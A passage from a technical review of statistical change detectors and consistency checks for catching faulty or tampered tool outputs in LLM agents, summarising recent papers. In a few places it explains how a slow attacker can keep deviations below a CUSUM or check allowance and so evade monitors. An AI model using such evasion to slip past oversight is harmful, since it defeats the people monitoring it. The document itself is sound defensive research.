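| Pass | 4.41 | 294.0 |
| Pass | 4.07 | 210.7 |
| Fail | 6.78 | 3,176 (alarm) |

Like CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts needs the data's distributions before and after the change. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) criticises both methods for this, since in practice people rarely know what the data will look like after a change.

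E-processes relax the requirement. An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 as long as nothing has changed, whatever rule is used to decide when to stop. An example is one of the gambler's euros, followed through all later calls. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a process ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so if the tool stays healthy, the chance that the euro ever grows to 20 is at most 5 percent.

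Shin and colleagues build a change detector, called an e-detector, by starting a new e-process at every call and taking either the sum of these processes, as in Shiryaev–Roberts, or their maximum, as in CUSUM. The e-detector's average value at any stopping time is no larger than the average number of calls so far, so a threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 calls.

An e-detector's assumptions depend on the bet. In the running example, a bet that pays 15 or 0.714 is fair or unfavourable to the gambler as long as a healthy tool's chance of failing the check is at most 2 percent at each call, given everything that came before. The calls don't have to be independent, and the chance can vary from call to call within that limit. The guarantee doesn't depend on the degraded tool's failure rate, but a poor guess at that rate makes detection slow.

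Averaging several e-detectors tuned to different failure rates makes the monitor less dependent on that guess, and the average is still an e-detector. For example, suppose a monitor averages three e-detectors, tuned to failure rates of 10, 30 and 60 percent, and the true rate is 30 percent. The average reaches the threshold of 1,000 by the time the middle e-detector reaches 3,000. This requires at most ln 3 = 1.10 more evidence on the log scale than using the middle one alone, or about two more calls.

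Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method by looking for an improvement in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results. They assumed only that the team's average margin had been −1 point or worse and that no game ended with a margin above 80. With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, more than ten seasons, the detector raised an alarm months into the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team, but it needed no model of how basketball scores vary. When healthy data vary like this, they recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts form. A lower, less conservative threshold for CUSUM would require a good sample or a reliable model of healthy behaviour.

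### Ranks in place of probabilities

Conformal test martingales require neither f₀ nor f₁. They assume that healthy observations are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same observations is equally likely. Independent observations from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, even if that distribution is unknown.

A scoring rule first gives each observation a number for how strange it is, such as the size of the residual. The detector then computes a p-value, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the observations are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A hypothetical gambler bets that small p-values will turn up more often than that. One such bet multiplies the gambler's capital by 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one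 of 1 halves it. The bet is fair because the multiplier averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread.

Shin and colleagues point out that the capital is an e-process, and that starting a new bet at every call therefore gives an e-detector with the usual guarantee on false alarms. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses these martingales to decide when a prediction model needs retraining. In one of its tests, which had a known change point, three different martingales began to rise sharply soon after the change and reached about 10⁷⁰. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents them as a way to detect changes in a stream over time, alongside tests that pick out single unusual observations.

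Working without the distributions has drawbacks. A fault can't be detected from the ranks unless it affects the scores. If the tool was already degraded at the first call, there is no change to detect. If it degrades later, the degraded outputs join the history used for ranking, which makes subsequent ones look less unusual. Evidence also builds slowly while the history is short. After 30 healthy calls, the strangest possible output has a p-value of 1/31 and multiplies the capital by only 2.8. After 1,000 healthy calls, the multiplier would be 15.8.

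### Agent runs and hallucinations

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, apply this kind of test to agents. A verifier, which is a separate model, scores each step of an agent's run for how likely the run is to succeed. After every step, E-valuator computes the likelihood ratio of all the scores so far, with failed runs in the numerator and successful runs in the denominator. The two distributions are unknown, so it trains a classifier for each step on past runs and converts its output with Bayes' rule. If 60 percent of past runs succeeded and the classifier now gives this one a 20 percent chance, the ratio is

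(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 6

An estimated ratio isn't an exact e-process, so the guarantee from Ville's inequality no longer holds. E-valuator therefore uses a separate set of successful runs to choose its threshold. It records the highest ratio in each run and sets the threshold so that, with high confidence, at most a chosen share of successful runs will ever exceed it.

On HotpotQA questions, with that share set at 40 percent, E-valuator stopped 78 percent of the failing runs and 31 percent of the successful ones. Stopping a run when the verifier's raw score fell below 0.4 stopped 84 percent of the failing runs but also 60 percent of the successful ones. Choosing a threshold for the raw scores with E-valuator's method stopped only 36 percent of the failing runs. It also stopped fewer successful runs, 12 percent, which accounts for part of the gap. A monitor that interrupts almost a third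 of successful runs would be too disruptive for many uses. E-valuator also isn't designed to detect when a fault begins. It predicts whether a whole run will fail, for whatever reason, so a tool fault affects its prediction only if the fault lowers the verifier's scores.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) questions whether E-valuator's added complexity is justified. It compares E-valuator with a single calibrated limit on the verifier's score, using mathematics problems. E-valuator caught somewhat more of the wrong solutions, but the simple limit raised its alarms earlier, after about half of the steps. The version of E-valuator based on Ville's inequality also exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate in two settings, at targets of 5 and 10 percent for solutions by the small model Mistral-7B.

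The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of test. At a permitted false-alarm rate of about 30 percent, monitors caught over 90 percent of Mistral-7B's wrong solutions when they used scores from a specialised verifier, but only about half when they used the probabilities Mistral-7B assigned to its own words.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* supports this with a direct application of Lorden's theory. The observations are 33 measurements for each token (a word or part of a word) in 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contain invented statements. The estimated divergence between invented and faithful tokens is 3.5, so for an average run length of 100 tokens, the smallest possible delay is about

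ln(100) / 3.5 = 1.3 tokens

The best detector, which feeds a neural network's output into a CUSUM, caught 24 percent of the onsets and took 11.5 tokens to detect those. The detectors' average delays were 56 to 66 tokens when every miss was counted as the longest possible delay.

Most of the shortfall comes from the score. The network condenses 33 measurements into one number that supplies only 0.78 units of evidence per token, which alone gives a predicted delay of ln(100)/0.78, or 5.9 tokens. The paper attributes the remaining factor of two to fast detection, since the formula is accurate only for long delays. Correcting the formula for the strong correlation between neighbouring scores makes its prediction worse, at about 126 tokens, because the detector catches an onset well within the roughly 22 tokens over which the scores stay correlated. A CUSUM that modelled the measurements as independent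 normal variables had a longer delay, 41 tokens, because its likelihood ratios were wrong. Replacing a linear score with a nonlinear one saved about 13 tokens, and accumulating evidence saved another 4 to 5.

Even these results depend on tolerating frequent false alarms. A typical text in the collection has 120 tokens, so an average run length of 100 makes a false alarm likely in many texts that contain no invention. An invented passage averages only about 11 tokens, so it has often ended by the time of a typical alarm.

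### Where tool outputs break the assumptions

Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that deployed language models need sequential change detection but rarely meet its textbook conditions. An agent chooses its next call based on earlier results, and tools create feedback loops, so exchangeability is hard to justify.

Dependence between calls can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the healthy tool fails its check on 2 percent of calls, but the failures come in bursts, perhaps when the network is busy, so that a call right after a failure has a 40 percent chance of failing. The CUSUM from the example then raises a false alarm roughly every 500 calls, compared with every 10,000 when failures are independent. The e-detector's guarantee fails too, because 40 percent is far above its 2 percent limit. Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM that uses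 the probability of each result given all earlier ones, so a failure right after another would count as much weaker evidence. But this version requires a model of how failures cluster when the tool is healthy, and few operators have the data to build one.

Agents also mix calls to different tools, and a fault in one tool can stay hidden for a long time if all calls enter a common sum. Suppose an agent uses four tools equally often, each with the 2 percent failure rate, and one degrades. Each call to the degraded tool adds 0.577 to the sum on average, but the three healthy tools together subtract 0.827 for every such call, so the sum has no upward trend. Keeping a separate sum for each tool, with likelihood ratios based on that tool's own failure rate, avoids this problem. It doesn't increase the rate of false alarms per call, because each call enters only one sum. The expected delay is still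 12 calls to the degraded tool, but the agent makes about 48 calls in total in that time.

Many agent runs end before then. If the tool degrades with ten calls to it left in the run, the chance of an alarm before the run ends is 48 percent. With five calls left, it is 16 percent. Lorden's theory concerns long streams and rare false alarms, so it is of little use for runs this short. A lower threshold would help somewhat but would cause more false alarms. Carrying each tool's sum over from one run to the next would help more, if the tool is the same for every run. The alarm may come too late for the first runs affected, but it can protect later ones.

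The last difficulty is the shortage of healthy data. A new tool that has failed its check once in 50 calls seems to have a failure rate of 2 percent, but a tool with a true rate of 6 percent has about a one in five chance of failing no more than once in 50 calls. At 6 percent, the example's average run length would be about 350 calls, well short of the intended 1,000. E-valuator also needs healthy data. It needs at least 59 successful runs to set a threshold that, with 95 percent confidence, will stop no more than 5 percent of successful runs. With fewer, it never raises an alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred labelled runs in total worked well.

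*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that learns from the stream itself what may have changed, for example by having a language model propose yes-or-no questions about the texts. The detector bets on the difference between the answer for each new text and the average answer over a fixed set of healthy texts. The guarantee on false alarms holds only in the limit as that set grows, but in the paper's experiments 30 healthy examples were enough to keep false alarms at or below the chosen level.

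These detectors found changes sooner than conformal test martingales with fixed scoring rules did on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and AI-drafted clinical notes. This is encouraging for tools that return free text, because nobody can list all their possible faults in advance. However, like the classical methods, this one assumes that observations are independent, and successive outputs within a single agent run rarely are.

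## Which change detectors have been tried on agents?

Researchers have tried CUSUMs, control charts and moving averages on agents, but most of these detectors respond to unusual behaviour by the agent, not to false tool outputs. A false output doesn't always cause unusual behaviour. On Friday, the shop's agent receives the tampered count of 46 and places no order, as on most healthy mornings. A monitor of the agent's behaviour therefore has nothing to detect, but one that compares the count with the expected count might detect the tampering.

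What a change detector can detect depends on the number it receives at each step. As Xie notes, you can often summarise a complex LLM system as a sequence of numbers and test it for changes, but a change may come from the users' prompts, the model, the search system or the tools.

Four systems monitor different quantities. Dubey monitors the individual steps of an agent's run. *The Informational Cost of Agency* (Hafez, Reid and Nazeri, 2026) measures how well observations and actions predict the next observation. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tracks the answers of a whole group of agents. Only *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) mainly checks the tool outputs themselves, by comparing each search result with the agent's current state.

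| System | Source of the expected value | How evidence accumulates | What it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey | Small network fitted on healthy runs | One CUSUM for each group of measurements | Mostly misbehaviour, some bad outputs |
| Hafez and colleagues | Average over a healthy period | Sliding window | A change anywhere between agent and environment |
| Helm and colleagues | Past average, fixed or moving | None, each time point stands alone | Changed behaviour |
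| Or | The agent's own state | Average over three steps | Bad outputs |

### Steps that become hard to predict

Dubey's monitor records three groups of measurements at each step. The first condenses the step's text into 32 numbers, using a fixed formula based on three-character sequences. The second describes the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. The third contains metadata, such as which tool the agent called, how long the step took and whether an error occurred. In later versions, the text includes the tool's results, so a corrupted result can affect the first group.

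Dubey forecasts the next step's measurements with an echo state network, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next through fixed random connections. Training adjusts only the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a forecast. This takes 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds for a conventional recurrent network.

For each group, the monitor scales the forecast errors by their usual size, squares the largest and averages the result over several networks. A CUSUM then adds up this surprise score, subtracting a fixed allowance for ordinary fluctuations at each step. If the allowance were 0.5 and the threshold 4, for example, a score that stayed one standard deviation above normal would add 0.5 per step and raise the alarm after eight steps. Because the sum doesn't use likelihood ratios, the guarantee on its average run length doesn't apply, so Dubey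 chooses the threshold from healthy runs.

Each of the three groups of measurements has its own CUSUM, and the highest one triggers the alarm. A single sum over all measurements would dilute a change that affects only the four word-probability measurements. In Dubey's simulations, using separate sums mattered more than the choice of network, and a conventional recurrent network did better than the echo state network when both used separate sums.

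The tests cover 2,823 agent runs, 770 of them with real tools, using small Qwen and Llama models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In most tests, Dubey injected a fault at a known step. The table shows how detection varied across nine collections of runs, some of which didn't contain every fault.

| Injected fault | Detected (%) |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself | 48–100 |
| Series of tool errors | 17–100 |
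| Abrupt change of goal | 66–86 in four of five collections |
| Malformed data in a tool's result | 5–50 |
| Wrong document | 0–20 |

The monitor was much better at detecting changes in what the agent did than at detecting bad content in a tool's result.

The echo state network also needs time to detect a fault. Dubey compared it with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a single step lies from the average healthy step and ignores earlier steps. In 1,002 runs with injected faults, the network's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps followed the fault's onset, 14 points higher with four to eight, and 40 points higher with nine or more. On two collections of short runs, a version of the Mahalanobis distance separated failing from healthy runs better than the network did.

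Most of the difference in detection rates between models is also explained by how long runs continued after onset. The monitor detected 38 percent of failures in Gemini runs and 57 percent in comparable Qwen runs, but the Gemini runs typically ended four steps after onset and the Qwen runs eight. Among runs with similar time left, the rates were 53 percent for Gemini and 56 percent for Qwen.

Many real failures may leave too little time to detect them. In AFTraj-2K, a collection by other researchers with 771 failed runs, 61 percent of the failures ended within three steps of onset, and only 7 percent lasted nine steps or more. The monitor's scores were informative, with an AUC of 0.745. But with false alarms limited to 5 percent, it detected only 4.8 percent of the failures, no better than raising alarms at random at that rate.

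### Healthy runs of another model

A monitor fitted on one model's healthy runs can be useless for another model. Dubey fitted one on healthy runs of Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, with matching tasks, tools and faults. The AUC was 0.527, barely above chance, and the monitor raised an alarm in 75 percent of healthy runs. Refitting it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUC to 0.885. An operator who changes the agent's model therefore has to refit the monitor on healthy runs of the new model.

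The monitor can raise many false alarms even with a matching baseline. In one test, it caught 54 percent of failures but raised alarms in 11 of 63 healthy runs. When Dubey increased the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, the monitor raised false alarms in 36 percent of healthy runs, even with a baseline collected at the same temperature.

The results are also weaker for failures that nobody injected. Of 30 runs at the higher temperature, 11 failed on their own, seven because the agent stopped without an answer. Dubey's monitors, which had not been recalibrated for these runs, did no better than chance at ranking failed runs above successful ones, and they caught one of three invented counts. The sample is too small to establish a detection rate, but the results suggest that high detection rates for injected loops may not carry over to other failures.

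### Content that looks wrong

Dubey added nine measurements of the tool results themselves to catch more corrupted outputs. They include how much a result differs from the query, whether it agrees with other results, whether its data format is valid and whether it contains unusual characters. A separate alarm reacts to these measurements immediately, without accumulating evidence.

Adding the new alarm raised detection from 27 to 58 percent in 313 runs with corrupted content. The improvement was greatest for malformed data, where the new alarm caught 90 percent of 58 cases, compared with 14 percent for the echo state network alone. Part of the overall gain may come from giving the new alarm its own allowance for false alarms, since a version with a shared allowance reached 45 percent.

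The new measurements detect corruption that is visible in the text, such as a document on an unrelated subject, which shares few words with the query. They made no difference in frameworks where the corruption left the result's text unchanged. Dubey also acknowledges that a wrong but well-formed number is undetectable from these data without an outside reference, so the monitor couldn't tell whether the correct stock count was 46 or 37.

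On ATBench, another outside collection, the monitor again detected problems in behaviour more often than problems in content. Without the added content measurements, it detected 51 percent of runs in which agents exceeded their authority, but only 4 percent of those involving inaccurate information.

Using a language model as a judge does not necessarily solve this. On one collection of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught all 21 changes of goal but only 18 percent of corrupted contexts. Dubey's monitor caught all the corrupted contexts in those runs but at most 20 percent of wrong documents elsewhere, which shows that detection depends heavily on the form of the corruption.

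A detector with access to the model's internals can also use its internal activity. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a monitor that compares this activity just before each action with that in trusted runs, and scores a run by its most abnormal step. The monitor can also include other warning signs, such as a tool call that returned an error, but a tool that fails without returning an error doesn't trigger that sign. The monitor flags failing runs, not individual bad outputs.

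### How well observations and actions predict each other

Hafez and colleagues measure the connection between an agent and its environment. Let S be an observation, A the action that follows and S′ the next observation. Bi-predictability is

P = MI(S, A; S′) / ( H(S) + H(A) + H(S′) )

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits. MI is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the observation and action reduces uncertainty about the next observation. MI can't exceed H(S′) or H(S) + H(A). These two add up to the denominator, so the smaller is at most half of it, and P can't exceed 0.5.

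Suppose S and A are independent coin flips, and S′ is heads when they match and tails otherwise. Each variable has an entropy of 1 bit. S and A together determine S′, so their mutual information with S′ is 1 bit and P is 1/3. If a fault then reverses a random 11 percent of the S′ values, the mutual information falls to 0.5 bits and P to 1/6.

The monitoring system, called the Information Digital Twin, calculates P over a sliding window. It also tracks the uncertainty about S′ given S and A, the uncertainty about S and A given S′, and the difference between the two. The system raises an alarm if any of these four measures moves more than three standard deviations from its healthy-period average. It needs only the agent's observations and actions.

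Hafez and colleagues tested the Information Digital Twin on 21 reinforcement-learning agents, which had learned by trial and error to move a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. These agents don't use language models. The researchers applied eight kinds of disturbance to each agent, for a total of 168 trials. The Information Digital Twin detected 89.3 percent of the disturbances, with a median delay of 42 windows. Monitoring the agent's reward detected 44.0 percent, with a median delay of 184 windows.

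The comparison favours the Information Digital Twin because it has four chances to raise an alarm and reward monitoring has only one. P alone detected 73.2 percent, which is a fairer figure to compare with reward monitoring's 44.0 percent. Each trial had about 700 windows after onset, and leaving the permitted range in any one of them counted as a detection. A normally distributed measure leaves that range by chance about once in 370 windows. Hafez and colleagues report no separate test of false alarms on undisturbed runs, so it isn't clear how many detections were coincidences.

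Repeated testing can cause many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared drift detectors on the output of language models that grade other models. A rolling z-test, which repeatedly checks whether recent data lie unusually far from normal, raised false alarms in 75 percent of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67 percent in another. An e-process raised them in 3 percent and still detected 83 to 100 percent of the drifts, depending on the kind of drift.

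Only two of the eight HalfCheetah disturbances altered the agent's observations, by adding 1 or 3 percent noise. The others changed gravity, pushed the robot or disturbed its actions. The Information Digital Twin missed the disturbance in 18 trials in total, so it must have caught it in at least 24 of the 42 trials with noisy observations, but the paper gives no separate rate for them. The delay of 42 windows is also far too long for most LLM agents. A new window begins every 50 time steps, so the delay is 2,100 steps, and even a single window covers 300.

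Some false outputs would leave P unchanged. If a tool starts reversing a risk scale, turning every 5 into a 1 and every 4 into a 2, its outputs are exactly as predictable as before. All four measures then stay the same unless the agent acts differently as a result. A frozen tool does drive P to zero, because a constant output has no entropy.

The companion paper *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) applies the same measure to 4,574 turns of conversation between Llama 3.1 8B and three other models. It treats the accumulated conversation as S, Llama's reply as A and the other model's next message as S′, and estimates the entropies from token frequencies. The method detected every injected contradiction, change of topic and irrelevant remark.

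These tests involved no tools. P tracked the conversation's structure better than its quality. It correlated significantly with text similarity in 29 of 34 conditions, but with a language model's quality ratings in only 15. Replacing 37 with 46 in an otherwise unchanged message would barely affect the token counts.

Other measures based on a model's replies can improve as its answers get worse. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy fell within 20 turns when models worked with their full conversation history. Their replies became more alike and stayed locally coherent, so the quality scores rose. A monitor that alerts only when scores fall would miss the problem, and one that alerts on any change wouldn't show whether the answers had become better or worse. Accuracy also fell too early for a detector to collect a healthy baseline. None of the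 paper's drift tests passed any of its three evaluations.

### When the healthy baseline moves

Helm and colleagues studied a setting in which even healthy behaviour changes. Five GPT-4o-mini agents ask one another questions and store the replies. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions change over time. The researchers represent each agent's answers as a point, with similar agents close together, and summarise the whole group as one number per round. A control chart raises an alarm when this number is too many standard deviations from its past average.

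With a fixed baseline from rounds 100 to 300, the chart repeatedly raised false alarms as the agents learned new answers. A moving baseline from the previous 200 rounds largely prevented them.

The researchers then made one agent replace some of its answers with a meaningless stock phrase, starting in round 400. When the share of these replies rose to 75 percent within ten rounds, the chart with the moving baseline clearly detected the change. When the same rise took 800 rounds, the group's number mostly stayed within the limits, although the other agents' accuracy slowly fell. The larger set of 100 repetitions per condition used a simple program instead of the language model. The calculation also used data from later rounds, so it did not test live monitoring.

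The weakness comes from the moving baseline. After a sudden, lasting change, new data gradually replace the old data in the baseline window. After 200 rounds, the baseline contains only data from after the change, and the chart is no more likely to raise an alarm than it was before the change.

A slow change can avoid detection from the start. Suppose the weather tool's residuals have a standard deviation of one degree and a fault adds another 0.002 degrees at every call. The baseline, which is the average of the last 200 residuals, lags about 100 calls behind, so new residuals average only 0.2 degrees above it. With limits of three standard deviations, the chart raises an alarm about every 310 calls, compared with every 370 for a healthy tool. After 5,000 calls, the reported temperature is ten degrees too high.

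Accumulating evidence doesn't remove the problem. Helm and colleagues point out that a CUSUM with a moving baseline also loses track of a lasting change once the old data have left the window. A slow attacker can keep each deviation below the CUSUM's allowance. In the example, an allowance of 0.5 degrees is larger than the excess of 0.2, so the sum would not trend upward. A fixed baseline would expose the slow fault but also raise alarms about legitimate changes. Helm and colleagues conjecture that this trade-off applies to every monitor.

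Their experiment concerns agents' answers, but tool outputs can be easier to monitor if an independent prediction is available. For example, a weather forecast follows the seasons, so the differences between a weather tool's readings and the forecast need not drift when the weather does. The baseline for those differences can then stay fixed, as long as the forecast remains equally accurate.

### Detectors that test the information itself

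Or's monitor borrows from the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing quantity such as an aircraft's position. The filter predicts the next measurement, compares it with the actual measurement and uses the difference, called the residual, to correct its estimate. In Or's system, the agent's current state is the prediction. A language-processing model turns each retrieved passage into a vector, and the residual is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the passage and the state. It is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

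The monitor squares this residual, divides it by a constant estimated from healthy runs, and averages the result over the last three steps. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds the 95th percentile of values from healthy runs.

Or's test used 120 HotpotQA runs of 30 steps each. From step 5, the search tool returned genuine passages for a different question. The monitor detected the problem in 79.2 percent of runs, after 7.8 steps on average. It also raised alarms in 79 percent of runs in a variant with delayed evidence, one of the few tests of late information. However, Or gives no false-alarm rate for whole healthy runs, and the agent was only a test bed, not optimised to answer the questions.

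The detection rate also depended heavily on the agent. The 79 percent came from an agent with a recovery mechanism that limits how far it adapts to new evidence. For an agent that adapted continually, the rate was 7 percent, because its state moved towards the wrong passages and the residual shrank. But according to the paper, the recovery mechanism intervenes only after an alarm, so both agents should behave alike until then. This description doesn't fully explain the large difference in detection.

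A simpler monitor found a real change in a deployed system. In *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026), the tools log the inputs and outputs of every call, and a separate agent reviews the logs in batches. The agent detected from a shift in the distribution of values that an endpoint had switched from percentages to decimals, returning 0.75 instead of 75. A single 0.75 could be a real percentage, but a long series with no value above 1 is unlikely to consist of percentages. This is one incident, and the paper doesn't report how many changes the monitor missed.

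The clearest evidence on stale information comes from *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026), which studied how an agent can tell when an answer it stored for reuse has gone out of date. Many memory systems give successes and failures equal weight. If such a counter adds 1 for a failure, subtracts 1 for a success and never falls below zero, it is a CUSUM designed to detect an extreme change, such as an answer's failure rate rising from 5 percent to 95 percent when it goes stale.

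Many changes are smaller. If the failure rate rises from 5 to 25 percent, successes still outnumber failures, so the counter falls by 0.5 per use on average and can reach its threshold only if failures happen to cluster. The earlier CUSUM that assumed too high a failure rate had the same problem. With the correct likelihood ratios, a failure counts almost seven times as much as a success.

Zhou and colleagues calculate that a counter with weights of 7 and −1 has a delay of 41 uses when set to allow one false alarm in about 160,000 healthy uses. The equal-weight counter takes 5.7 times as long. With one false alarm in three million uses, the delay rises to only 54 uses, and the equal-weight counter takes 13 times as long.

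They then tested five open models on questions about a knowledge base while editing its facts. Counters modelled on two existing memory systems served 7.0 to 13.5 times as many stale answers as the paper's full method, which also tests each stored answer before using it. By the end, the counters had left about half of 156 stale memories in use, while the likelihood-ratio rule had left 2 percent.

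The detector needs a right-or-wrong label for each stored answer. In these experiments, the label came from a known correct answer or from running code. The shop's agent can use neither for a stock count, so it would need another way to check whether the count is right.

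## What do consistency checks add?

Consistency checks can catch a false output on the first bad call, whereas a change detector usually needs several. They compare an output with something that should agree with it: the permitted format and range, other outputs in the same run, a repeated call, a second source or the underlying data. A check misses an error if whatever it compares the output with contains the same error.

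### Format and range

The least demanding check is a rule about what the tool can return, which takes almost no time and needs no extra call. The shop's agent could reject any stock count that isn't a whole number between 0 and 200, the capacity of the shelf. This would catch a count of −3 or an error message in place of a number, but it would miss every false count from the shop's week because they all lie between 20 and 118.

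Dubey, whose statistical monitor missed much of the corrupted content, also built a check of this kind. The check raises an alarm when a result fits none of the shapes its tool can return. Unlike the monitor, it needs no healthy runs for calibration. It raised no alarms in 1,825 healthy runs, which suggests a true false-alarm rate below 0.2 percent. It caught 46 percent of the runs with injected context corruption, and 215 of its 218 alarms came within one step of the corruption's onset. It missed the other 54 percent because the corrupted results still had a shape the tool could return.

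Incomplete results often pass such checks. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports an audit of 15 scientific databases that agents reach through ToolUniverse, a collection of research tools. The audit confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases, and missing data or fields were the most common problem. For example, the interface to BiGG Models, a database of metabolic models, returned an empty organism field for a model whose organism appears on the website. The test cases targeted suspected failures, so this rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary calls fail.

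A rule can catch missing data if the output also shows how much there should be. If the inventory tool listed the bins it had counted, the agent could see that the 44 pieces came from only one of the shop's two bins.

### Arithmetic and other outputs in the same run

The shop's agent could also ask the till how many pieces it has sold. Tuesday's count minus later sales, plus any deliveries, should equal the current count. The till recorded 16, 23 and 21 sales between the morning counts, so the agent should expect 81, 58 and 37 pieces. The faulty tools differ from these numbers as follows:

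| Tool | Wed | Thu | Fri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | +16 | +23 | +21 |
| Replayed | +37 | +39 | +81 |
| Frozen | +16 | +39 | +60 |
| Silently wrong | −37 | −27 | −17 |
| Tampered | +3 | +7 | +9 |

If the agent allows a difference of up to 5 pieces for theft, breakage and scanning mistakes, it catches the tampering on Thursday and the other four faults on Wednesday. It would miss the tampering if it subtracted each day's sales from the previous day's reported count, because the differences would then be only 3, 4 and 2.

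This check requires one extra call and assumes that Tuesday's count and the till are right. It doesn't detect the delayed tool, whose numbers are correct for the morning. An attacker who knows about the allowance can also stay within it. Adding 5 pieces on Friday gives a count of 42, which passes the check and still prevents the order, because the agent orders only below 40.

Dubey used similar arithmetic to check agents' conclusions. One check recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results it received, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task required. The table compares these checks with the statistical monitor on the same runs, at two sampling temperatures.

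| | Failures caught, normal temperature | False alarms | Failures caught, high temperature | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed totals | 60% | 0 of 63 | 65% | 0 of 38 |
| Totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 | 96% | 0 of 38 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 | 40% | 6 of 38 |

Dubey wrote the checks after looking at failures in the normal-temperature runs, so the results on those runs may overstate how well the checks work. On 120 new runs, with the checks unchanged, recomputing totals caught 54 percent of failures, and adding the required-calls check raised this to 93 percent. There were again no false alarms, this time across 64 healthy runs.

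Consistency checks have a clear advantage over the monitor, but mainly in catching the agent's own mistakes, such as adding wrongly or skipping a step. They use the tool results without verifying them. If a truncated read leaves out half of the sales data and the agent adds the remaining rows correctly, the recomputed total will match the agent's total even though both are wrong.

### Repeating the call

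Repeating a call can reveal a temporary fault. If the network randomly garbles one reply in twenty, two identical replies are good evidence that neither is garbled.

If a fault persists, a repeated call usually returns the same wrong answer. The outdated copy still gives 58 on Friday, the frozen tool still gives 97, and the query still leaves out a bin. An attacker who changed 37 to 46 can make the same change to the second reply. Of these faults, a repeated call might expose only the replay, if Wednesday's first call returns 118 and the second returns 97.

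Such a repetition adds little evidence about whether a tool is faulty. A healthy tool almost certainly repeats its correct answer, and a tool with a lasting fault almost certainly repeats its wrong one. The likelihood ratio used in change detection is then close to 1, so its logarithm, which measures the added evidence, is close to zero. This remains true after ten more calls. In Dubey's experiments, retrying a broken tool likewise returned the same broken result.

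Repeated calls also take time. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a set of checks on agents' reports that includes fetching every cited web page again and rerunning calculations. It puts the added delay at 200 to 500 milliseconds. Repeating a call that changes something is riskier because it may, for example, place a second order. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* therefore adds a wrapper that checks, before repeating a call, whether the intended change has already taken effect.

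### Does checking change the agent's answer?

Tao and Yin built a benchmark, ToxicBench, to test whether agents check false outputs and whether checking leads them to the right answer. A program between the agent and its tools runs the real tool and then alters the result, for example by multiplying a total, swapping two labels or supplying an outdated description of a column. The data behind the tool stay correct, so the agent can still find the right answer. Most tasks use made-up tables, typically with three to six rows.

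On 118 tasks with a GPT model, success rates were 92 to 99 percent with correct outputs, depending on the software framework that ran the agent. They fell by 26 to 39 percentage points when the program altered the first relevant output. Tao and Yin compared three models on a smaller set of 58 tasks. This table averages the success rates over three frameworks:

| Model | Numerical tasks, correct outputs (%) | Numerical tasks, altered output (%) | Label and meaning tasks, correct outputs (%) | Label and meaning tasks, altered output (%) |
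|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99 | 49 | 100 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 78 | 94 | 85 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 86 | 53 | 100 | 67 |

Agents often didn't check tool outputs. They gathered new relevant evidence in only 21 percent of runs with a wrongly scaled total or a swapped label, compared with 67 percent of runs with outdated metadata. The share of runs in which they recovered nearly matched the share in which they checked or noticed a problem, so checking usually helped when correct evidence was available.

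The type of check matters too. In one task, the tool returned "Control −0.145" when the value belonged to the treatment group. Checking whether the value was a plausible size would miss this error, but an agent that went back to the data rows assigned the value to the correct group.

Tao and Yin then tested three remedies with Claude Haiku 4.5, all of which gave the agent a second attempt and kept the second answer:

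| Method | Correct answers with an altered output (%) | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89 | 16.9 |
| Second attempt starts afresh | 100 | 35.9 |
| Second attempt checks the first answer | 90 | 33.6 |
| Both attempts get a checklist, and the second checks the first answer | 97 | 39.8 |

Agents that retried did at least as well as agents told to check. But the gap between 100 and 90 percent may partly come from the automatic scoring. On a separate set of 20 tasks, the scorer accepted 80 percent of the answers from the plain checking method, while human raters accepted all of them. The experiment therefore shows no clear gain from instructions to check over an ordinary retry, but it doesn't show that they are harmful.

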